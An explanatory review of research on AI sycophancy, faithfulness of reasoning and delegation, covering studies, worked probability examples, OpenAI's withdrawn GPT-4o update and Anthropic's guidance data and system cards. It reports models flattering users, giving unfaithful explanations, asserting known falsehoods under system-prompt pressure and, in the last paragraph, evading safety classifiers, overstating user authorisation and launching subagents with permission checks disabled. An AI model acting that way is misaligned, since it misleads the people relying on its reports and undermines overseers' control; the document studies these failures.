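# Sycophancy and Reasoning Faithfulness in AI Delegation: Evidence and Research Gaps

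## What do sycophancy, faithful reasoning and delegation mean?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage. Developers then train these models further to answer questions and follow instructions. Many assistants can now also work as AI agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a web browser or an email account, over many steps to finish a task. People give these systems whole tasks and often act on the result without repeating the work.

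Sycophancy means shifting an answer, judgement or action towards what the other party believes or wants, against the evidence. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Sycophancy and unfaithful reasoning can occur separately. Suppose a purchasing manager asks an assistant to vet a new supplier and mentions that she already likes the firm. The assistant might approve the firm because she likes it and give that as its reason, which is sycophantic but faithful. Or it might reach a sound verdict but give reasons that played no part in it.

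### Forms of sycophancy

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters powerful people for gain. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive from the definition. Most experiments cannot observe intent, so researchers now use the word for a pattern in a model's output. Four forms of that pattern matter for delegated work.

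The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who says that 18 − 12 = 5 and a model that repeats the 5. The paper counts this as sycophancy only if the model answers 6 when the prompt contains no opinion, because otherwise the experimenter cannot tell whether the model deferred to the user or didn't know the answer.

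A model can also drop a correct answer when a user pushes back. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants questions and then replied to their answers, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The reply contains no evidence, yet Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

Excessive praise is a third form of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants commented more positively on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. Praise and agreement need not occur together. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment that strengthened or weakened each independently inside a model.

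The last form, accepting a flawed instruction, matters most for agents. Programmers call it an "XY problem" when someone asks for help with an attempted solution instead of the underlying problem. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion to otherwise unchanged tasks from six existing benchmarks. Scores fell for all five models tested. The largest drop was for Gemini 3.1 Pro on command-line tasks, from 67.4% to 36.0%, a relative drop of 46.7%; Claude Opus 4.8 lost 9.1% on the same benchmark. Some of the decline may not be sycophancy, since a competent engineer with no wish to please can also lose time on a plausible wrong lead.

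How an agent words its reply may matter less than what it does to the work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) therefore scores agents on the state of the files after a user falsely accuses them of an error, regardless of how apologetic their replies are.

Not every change of mind is sycophantic. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that sycophancy requires three conditions: the user gives a cue, the response moves towards it, and the move makes the response a worse guide to the truth. A response can meet these conditions without saying anything false, for instance by leaving out a correction or a relevant alternative. If the manager produces a bank reference and the assistant softens its warning about the supplier's finances, the change is justified. If she only repeats that she trusts the firm and the assistant drops the warning, all three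 conditions hold. Li and colleagues have tested the definition on only 48 items so far.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. Although 94.3% of the experts thought sycophancy a significant problem, their individual ratings varied widely. They rated dropping a correct answer under pushback as the clearest case, and indirect flattery, through tone or softened criticism, as close to neutral. The disagreement also affects measurement. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark of factual pushback but the least on a benchmark of social validation, so a sycophancy score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which form it measures.

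### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually build an assistant in stages. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called the preference model, to predict these choices, then trains the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, this training will reward agreement.

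Sharma and colleagues looked for this tendency in Anthropic's preference data. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict from these labels which reply people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%, and people were also more likely to choose truthful replies. They then tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher in 45% of cases.

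The same paper contains evidence against a simple version of this explanation. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and using the preference model to pick the best of several replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy.

Expert opinion on the cause of sycophancy is firmer than the evidence. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% agreed that preference learning is the primary cause, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and unable to separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages of training. Base models already shifted their answers towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted them further when the claim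 came from a professor than when it came from a stranger with a record of being wrong. After a bare objection, though, the base models mostly kept their answers, while every version with later training gave up its answers more often.

That result suggests that training after the base model causes the yielding, but it doesn't show that human preferences in particular are responsible. In the Tülu 3 family, yielding appeared after supervised fine-tuning and fell during the preference stage, whereas in the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage. These were mainly small models answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so the findings may not hold for large assistants that reason at length.

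*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) explains that preference training scores a single reply, while agent training rewards progress over many steps and, above all, completion of the task. An agent may have gone through both, so an explanation based on people's preferences among single replies does not necessarily apply to it.

### Faithfulness and four kinds of text

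Many models write out steps before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. The computation happens in the model's numerical layers, and the trace may or may not follow it, even though the trace reads like a record of how the model reached its answer.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. It does not have to list every internal operation. They set four criteria:

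- **Causal relevance:** the stated steps make a difference. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step was idle.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from some other source.
- **Completeness:** the explanation leaves out no critical factor.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law.

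Soundness fits awkwardly among these criteria. Barez and colleagues call all four jointly necessary, but they also concede that a model can reason badly, in which case a faithful account would show the bad reasoning. The first three matter more to a delegator, because an accurate account of a mistake allows someone to catch it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A, written P → C → A. Unfaithful reasoning has a shortcut, P → A, that bypasses the chain of thought. The manager's remark that she likes the supplier might influence the verdict through this shortcut, while the trace includes only accounts and delivery times. Researchers look for such shortcuts with hint tests, which plant a cue in a question and check whether the model's answer follows the cue and whether its chain of thought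 acknowledges this.

Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, because a fluent, coherent trace can still misdescribe what produced the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) draws this distinction and warns that hallucination research uses "faithfulness" differently, to mean whether an output matches the user's input.

A further source of confusion is that people use "the model's reasoning" for four different texts.

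| Text | What it contains | Who sees it | In the supplier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | What the model writes while working towards an answer | The developer, and anyone who runs an open model; often not the user | Pages of working on the firm's accounts |
| Reasoning summary | A shortened version of the trace | The user or programmer, if the product displays it | "Checked the accounts, then compared delivery records" |
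| Explanation in the answer | The reasons the model gives alongside its conclusion | Everyone who reads the answer | "I recommend the firm because its debts are low" |
| Work report | An agent's account of what it did | Whoever assigned the task | "I read three years of accounts and found no lawsuits" |

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the reasoning text that Claude models return is always a summary of the trace, and many of the models return no reasoning text by default. An older Anthropic page, *extended thinking*, gives preventing misuse as a reason for summarising. A user who reads a summary relies on the trace to reflect the computation and on the summary to reflect the trace.

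Findings about one text do not transfer to another. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a result that internal traces may be more faithful than the visible output. The texts are easy to confuse. Barez and colleagues, for example, list a misleading explanation among the failures of chain of thought, although the model wrote it on request after it had answered. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding digit by digit and carrying, the method that schools teach. Researchers who examined the inside of the model found that it had combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size.

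A work report differs from the other three because it describes events outside the model. If an agent says it read three years of accounts, a log of the files it opened can confirm or refute that, but not whether the accounts were the real reason for its verdict.

### Delegation and its three directions

In delegation, one party (the delegator) gives another (the delegatee) a task and some authority over how to do it. Either party may be a person or an AI system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes delegation from merely splitting a task into pieces. Delegation also assigns responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

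They describe three directions of delegation, and vetting a supplier can involve all three. The manager delegates the vetting to the assistant and lets it decide what to check (person to AI). The assistant asks a second AI system to search court records (AI to AI). Here the assistant is an orchestrator, a system that splits a task into parts, and the second system is a subagent, which receives one part. The assistant also asks an employee to phone the supplier and find out whether it can handle a large order (AI to person).

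Instructions pass down this chain and reports come back up. The manager may read only the assistant's final note. If the employee heard hesitation on the phone, or the subagent could not open half the records, she learns of it only if it is in the note. She also cannot easily check the verdict, because that would mean repeating much of the work. Tomašev and colleagues call this low verifiability, and say that such tasks need either a highly trustworthy delegatee or expensive oversight.

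The paper borrows several ideas from the study of human organisations. One is the principal-agent problem, which arises when a principal delegates to an agent (in economics, anyone who acts for someone else) whose motivations differ from the principal's. The agent may then withhold information or put its own interests first. Tomašev and colleagues say that most present AI systems arguably have no hidden agenda, though they note that models have behaved as if they had one in controlled experiments. They see a similar problem in rewards that only partly capture what the designer wanted. Preference training can produce this kind of mismatch because it rewards replies that people like, whereas the manager wants an accurate verdict.

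The zone of indifference is the range of instructions that a delegatee carries out without critical thought. For current AI systems, the paper argues, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and a model complies with whatever falls inside them. Long delegation chains make this riskier. If the manager's "see whether this firm is sound" becomes "confirm that this firm is sound" in the brief to the subagent, no filter stops the new wording, because it isn't unsafe. The subagent may then look only for evidence that the firm is sound, and the error passes back up the chain as a finding. The paper calls for agents that notice such ambiguity and query the request or ask a person to verify it.

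An authority gradient is a large difference in experience or authority that hinders communication. The term comes from aviation, and researchers have since applied it to medicine. A senior person may overestimate what a junior colleague knows and give incomplete instructions, or the junior colleague may notice a problem and keep quiet. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an AI delegatee, like the junior colleague, may be reluctant to challenge, modify or reject a request from a person or another AI system because of sycophancy and a bias towards following instructions.

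This remark is an argument, and the paper reports no experiment on it. The evidence the paper cites includes the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which tested only assistants responding to human users, not one AI system giving a task to another.

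## Why do they matter more when someone acts on the output?

A manager who asks an assistant to vet a supplier will decide whether to sign the contract largely based on the reply. The more often the assistant would approve a bad supplier, the less she can rely on its approval. A sycophantic assistant would do so often, so its approval is weak evidence that the supplier is good.

### How sycophancy empties an approval

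Suppose a manager asks an assistant to review a plan that has an even chance of being good. A sound assistant approves 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 good plans and 100 bad ones, it approves 90 good and 20 bad, so its approval raises the chance that the plan is good from 50% to 82% (90 out of 110). A sycophantic assistant approves 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. Its approval raises the chance only to 54% (95 out of 175), so the manager learns very little from it.

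By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that the plan is good by the approval rate for good plans divided by the approval rate for bad ones. This likelihood ratio is 4.5 for the sound assistant and about 1.2 for the sycophantic one. The sycophantic assistant approves slightly more of the good plans, and all the harm comes from the bad plans it approves, so someone who mostly brings it good plans may find it excellent.

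If the manager only reads the approvals, she ends up with a mistaken belief, which she can still correct. If she carries out every approved plan, she carries out 80 bad ones instead of 20. If she learned that the assistant is sycophantic, she would lower her confidence in each approved plan to the correct 54%, but she would still have to redo the work to find out which 80 of the 175 are bad.

Extra reviewers help only if they judge for themselves. If the output is as likely to be right as wrong before review, each independent approval from a sound reviewer multiplies the odds that it is right by 4.5, so three approvals raise the probability to 99%. If the second and third reviewers copy the first, the probability stays at 82%, the same as after one approval.

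| Approvals the manager receives | Chance that the plan is good |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One, sycophantic | 54% |
| Three, sycophantic but independent | 63% |
| One, sound | 82% |
| Three, sound, but the second and third copy the first | 82% |
| Three, sound, but the second and third each copy the first half the time | 92% |
| Three, sound and independent | 99% |

It would take nine independent sycophantic approvals to match one sound approval. Independence is also hard to achieve, because reviewers that run on the same model or read the same flawed document can make the same mistake without copying each other. Measuring how often AI reviewers follow one another requires experiments on groups of agents.

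An unfaithful explanation hides the copying. Suppose the second reviewer approves the supplier because the first one did, but writes that the delivery records look good, and the third does the same but cites the firm's ownership. The manager reads three different reasons and counts three independent judgements. She believes the approval is 99% likely to be right, when the true figure is 82%. Nearly one in five such approvals will be wrong, compared with the roughly one in 90 she expects.

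Suppose instead she knows later reviewers copy half the time. If they always admit it, she can use 82% when both copied, 95% when one did and 99% when neither did. If they never admit it, she has to use 92% for every plan and can't tell which approvals deserve a second look. A faithful explanation lets the reader discount a sycophantic approval, though it doesn't make the approval any sounder.

### When the assistant also supplies the evidence

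Assistants usually give evidence along with a verdict. Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that even a careful reader can't rely on that evidence to judge the verdict if the assistant selects it to suit her. They treat sycophancy as biased sampling, which can mislead an unbiased reader even if every statement is true.

In this model, a user starts with some data, d₀, and assigns each hypothesis h the probability p(h | d₀). She samples one hypothesis, h*, from these probabilities and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and returns a new piece of data from the true process. The user multiplies her belief in each hypothesis by the probability that it would produce this data. Over many rounds, she converges on the truth if it is among her hypotheses.

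A sycophantic chatbot draws the new data from p(d | h*) instead, so it returns the kind of example she would expect to see if she were right. She doesn't know this and updates as before. Batista and Griffiths average the result over all the hypotheses she might have stated and all the data she might have received:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The left side is the user's belief after the conversation, and the right side is her belief before it. They are equal because the chatbot's data arrive with exactly the frequencies that her own beliefs predict, so on average her belief does not change. But any single user keeps receiving data that fit h* and becomes steadily surer of it.

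If 100 managers each think, after a first look at the supplier's accounts, that the firm is 60% likely to be sound, about 60 will tell the assistant that it seems sound and 40 that it doesn't. After a long exchange, about 60 will be nearly certain that it is sound and 40 nearly certain that it isn't, whatever the truth. This split depends on the model's assumption that people state their views in proportion to their beliefs. If every manager instead stated the view she thought more likely, all 100 would end up convinced that the firm was sound.

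Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose that sequence.

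| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Numbers that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 offered without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The unmodified model, which had no instruction to agree, had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking but given no instructions about the sequences, and 11.8% of them found the rule. That rate is no worse than the unmodified model's, which fits the view that the selection of evidence does more harm here than flattery.

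The confidence results are stronger than the discovery results. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting sequences could be chance (p = 0.14). Discovery was significantly lower with the unmodified model than with the contradicting sequence, but only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04). More people also dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating. The puzzle took about five minutes and nothing depended on the answer, so it is unclear how far the result applies to a manager with money at stake.

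The model also assumes an unsuspecting user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It simulates 100-round conversations about a yes-or-no question, in which the chatbot gives the most validating reply available with a fixed probability and an impartial one otherwise. It measures how often a perfectly rational user becomes 99% certain of the wrong answer. With an unsuspecting user and a chatbot that always validated and could invent facts, this happened in half of the conversations. The rate fell when the chatbot could state only true facts, and when the user knew that it might be sycophantic, but neither change eliminated the problem. The simulations had no human participants, so they show what can happen to an ideal reasoner, not how often it happens to people.

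### What sycophantic advice does to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports the largest test with real personal conflicts. The researchers first compared 11 models with human judgements on three sets of prompts: 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful, deceitful or otherwise questionable actions. They measured each model's endorsement rate, the share of approving replies among those that clearly approved or disapproved of the user's action. Across the models, the rate was 51% for the Reddit posts and 47% for the questionable actions.

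The paper's headline finding is that models "affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans", a phrase repeated in the university's own account, Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points, though most readers would take it as a relative increase. The news site The Decoder reads the paper's chart in percentage points, and the underlying numbers support that reading. On the general requests, people endorsed the user 39.1% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), lists rates for the models from 77.2% to 94.3%, averaging about 87%. The gap is therefore 48 percentage points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at only 58%. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts,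 because the human rate there is zero by design.

The endorsement rate excludes replies that took no clear side. On the general requests, these made up between 57% and 86% of each model's replies and 68% of human replies. When Cheng and colleagues counted explicit endorsements as a share of all replies, the gap disappeared for two of the 11 models. They ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models that developers have since replaced, so the rates describe only that generation.

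Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

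Participants who received the sycophantic replies were more convinced they were right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.0 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received the sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

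The results suggest that users may not notice sycophancy. Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher, and in both the imagined and real disputes they trusted the AI more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much. According to Stanford, participants rated the sycophantic and critical versions as equally objective.

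The experiments had no group without AI, which makes the size of these effects hard to interpret. Every participant got responses from either an AI that took their side or one that condemned them, so the one-point difference in the real conflicts could come from the sycophantic model raising people's conviction, the critical model lowering it, or both.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing group and reached a more reassuring result. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or where the stock market would go. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after a chat with an ordinary AI model, or after a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

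The ordinary model was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the advice to push people further apart. The more sycophantic model weakened the convergence but did not push people further apart than having no AI.

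Their explanation is that people expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments in the conversation. In the approval example, a manager who knows the assistant is sycophantic would move from 50% to 54% instead of 82%, so she gains little but isn't misled. The discounting depends on experience, though. People who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than those who used them less, and the benefit was smaller when the AI was more sycophantic than people were used to.

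The findings of Conlon and Schwardmann are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. An average improvement across 30 short economic decisions can coexist with harm in quarrels, where people badly want to be in the right and no fact in the conversation settles the matter, and with the rare runaway conversations that Chandra and colleagues simulated. For ordinary advice, however, the comparison with no AI is more relevant, and it gives little support to the claim that sycophancy makes people worse off than if they had never asked an AI.

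### How often people follow the advice

A bad approval does harm only if someone follows it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, measured how often people follow an AI's advice. The study recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group reported following the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, which had also received suggestions.

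People did not become noticeably more careful as the stakes rose. More than 60% reported following advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% did. Giving the model personal information about participants slightly raised the share who reported following its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

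Sycophancy as a whole did not predict whether people followed the advice, but one component, flattery, did. Luettgau and colleagues had not planned the analysis of components and did not vary flattery experimentally. People who were already inclined to act may have drawn more compliments from the model. All the data on following advice were self-reported, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The advice was mostly harmless, and a filter removed the few dangerous replies before anyone saw them.

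### Advice and delegated work

None of these studies observed someone handing a task to an AI. Cheng and colleagues, Luettgau and colleagues, and Conlon and Schwardmann all studied advice, where the AI commented and the person decided what to do. Batista and Griffiths's experiment comes closest to delegation because the chatbot chose which evidence to present, but participants still saw every sequence and drew their own conclusions.

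In delegated work, the assistant may gather the evidence, reach the verdict and carry it out, so the person sees much less. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's choices converged more when the AI raised a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. Delegation could remove that protection, because a manager who receives one line saying that the supplier passed has no opposing arguments to weigh.

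Delegated work can also be easier to check than advice. It often leaves files, logs or test results to inspect, whereas someone who asks for advice about a quarrel can't look up whether they were right. The approval example assumes that the assistant's error rates are fixed, but in strategic models of checking they can change with how often the delegator checks.

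## How often do assistants in use yield to their users?

Outsiders depend largely on what AI companies publish about sycophancy in ordinary use, because those companies hold the records of what people ask their assistants. Sycophancy became a product issue in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation begins. On Monday it started to restore the earlier version of the model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.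 About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits the view that training on people's preferences can reward agreement. However, the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the button-based signal.

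OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. User ratings are poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to rate sycophantic replies more highly.

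OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch. Neither of its two accounts of the update gives the share of replies that were sycophantic before or after it.

### A count from real conversations

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) does give a rate. The company randomly sampled 1 million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026, and about 639,000 remained after it filtered for unique users. An automated classifier then picked out 37,657 conversations, about 6% of the filtered sample, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Requests for facts or general opinions did not count. The largest topics were health and wellness (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%).

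A second classifier judged whether Claude had been sycophantic. The criteria were whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. The grading model was itself Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Conversations seeking guidance | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All | 9% |
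| About spirituality | 38% |
| About relationships | 25% |
| In which the user pushed back | 18% |
| In which the user did not push back | 9% |

The grader could not determine who was right in a quarrel, so Anthropic's standard was whether Claude's verdict went further than the conversation could support, for example by agreeing that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. It also helped people read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

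Relationship conversations were 12% of all guidance conversations, and a quarter of them were sycophantic. That is 3% of all guidance conversations, or about a third of the sycophantic ones. The rate across the other domains combined was about 7%. Spirituality had a higher rate than relationships but fewer sycophantic conversations, so Anthropic concentrated its training on relationships.

Anthropic partly attributes the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations to pushback. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains, and Claude was more often sycophantic when they did. But this difference is too small to explain much. If pushback adds nine percentage points to the rate in every domain, six more cases of pushback per hundred conversations would raise the rate by only about half a point, while the gap between relationships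 and the other domains is about 18 points. Pushback may increase sycophancy more in conversations about quarrels than elsewhere, or, as Anthropic also suggests, Claude may struggle to stay neutral when it has heard only one side.

Another weakness of the comparison between 18% and 9% is that Claude can fail one of the grader's criteria, keeping a position under challenge, only when the user pushes back. Conversations with pushback therefore contain an extra way to fail. Real users who push back may also add facts that justify a change of mind, and the grader has to judge from the transcript whether they have.

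The percentages are also slightly inconsistent. If users pushed back in about 15% of conversations, rates of 18% in those conversations and 9% in the rest would imply an overall rate slightly above 10%. The difference may come from how Anthropic averaged across domains, but it is too small to affect the main result.

### What the 9% leaves out

Anthropic warns that its automated graders may have misclassified some conversations. Its staff refined the graders' instructions and checked a small number of results by hand, using conversations that users had permitted them to read. Even modest errors can distort the measured rate when the behaviour is uncommon. As a hypothetical example, if the grader caught 80% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, a measured rate of 9% would correspond to a true rate of about 5%, because many of the flagged conversations would be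 false alarms. The measured 25% for relationships would correspond to about 27%. These errors would therefore distort the overall rate more than the contrast between domains.

A grader from the same family as the model may share its blind spots. If both treat warm agreement as ordinary courtesy, the grader will pass replies that a stricter judge would fail. Human graders would not settle every such case either, since the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed disagreed about softened criticism and other indirect flattery.

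The transcripts don't show what users did after reading Claude's replies. In 22% of the guidance conversations, users mentioned also seeking support from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. Others told Claude that they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. A sycophantic reply probably matters more to someone with no second opinion, but the transcripts can't confirm this without data on outcomes. Multiplying the 9% by the share of people who followed AI advice in the study by Luettgau and colleagues would not reliably estimate how often sycophantic advice changes what people do. People might follow such advice more readily than other advice, since it recommends what they already wanted to do, or they might have done the same thing without it.

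The most important limit for delegation is that Anthropic counted only requests for personal guidance. The count leaves out work such as reviewing code, summarising meetings or vetting a supplier for a company. The rate of sycophancy in such work could be lower, because a supplier's accounts and delivery records constrain the answer more than one person's story of a quarrel does. It could also be higher, because an agent makes many small judgements that the user never sees and so never disputes.

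### Training against sycophancy

Anthropic used its findings to train two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It first identified the kinds of pushback that often led to sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a large amount of one-sided detail. It then built these patterns into synthetic training conversations about relationships. For each scenario, Claude produced two responses, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Unlike the thumbs-up signal in OpenAI's update, this grade does not depend on whether a user enjoyed the reply.

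To measure the result, Anthropic ran what it calls a stress test. Its staff took real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. They gave the new model the first part of each conversation as though it had written the earlier replies, a technique called prefilling. Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so it is less likely to change course when it appears to have already agreed with the user.

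In this test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when discussing relationships. One user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. The older Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer back and forth when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages themselves were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

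The halving applies only to the stress test, which consists of conversations chosen because they had gone wrong, so it does not mean that the 25% rate in ordinary use fell to 12.5%. The choice of conversations may also exaggerate the improvement. If some of them came from Opus 4.6, that model was tested partly on its own known failures, while Opus 4.7 was not.

Anthropic does not claim that the synthetic training data caused the drop in sycophancy, because many other things changed between the two models. The synthetic conversations covered only relationships, yet sycophancy fell across all the guidance domains. The effect of that training may have carried over to the other domains, but a general change in the new model would produce the same pattern. Anthropic would need to train two otherwise identical models, one without the synthetic data, to separate these explanations.

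### Measures in later system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's cards from 2026 suggest that progress has been uneven. In June, Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but qualified this with a remark about "wet blanket" responses, a phrase that ordinarily suggests dampening someone's enthusiasm.

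That qualification affects how to interpret a sycophancy score, because a model that objected to everything, including good plans, could score perfectly on a test that measures only excessive agreement.

The next two cards concern broader measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports the best results to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which scores a model's conduct in many test situations. It also reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers two versions of one model with different safeguards and reports slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Opus 5.

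According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It complied more often than those models with system-prompt requests to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. It was also somewhat readier than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

This pressure comes from a different party than in the guidance study. The business that builds a product on a model usually writes the system prompt, and the person using the product may never see it. If a software company sold a tool for vetting suppliers and instructed the model to describe every check as thorough, the model would be yielding to the company and misleading the manager who reads the report. She would have no reason to suspect sycophancy, since she had expressed no opinion for the model to agree with.

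These measures also differ in how closely they resemble delegated work. Anthropic's guidance study and stress test both used chat. The September card also draws on monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company, where the model did real tasks with tools. The monitoring found rare cases in which the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with even rarer ones in which it launched subagents with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

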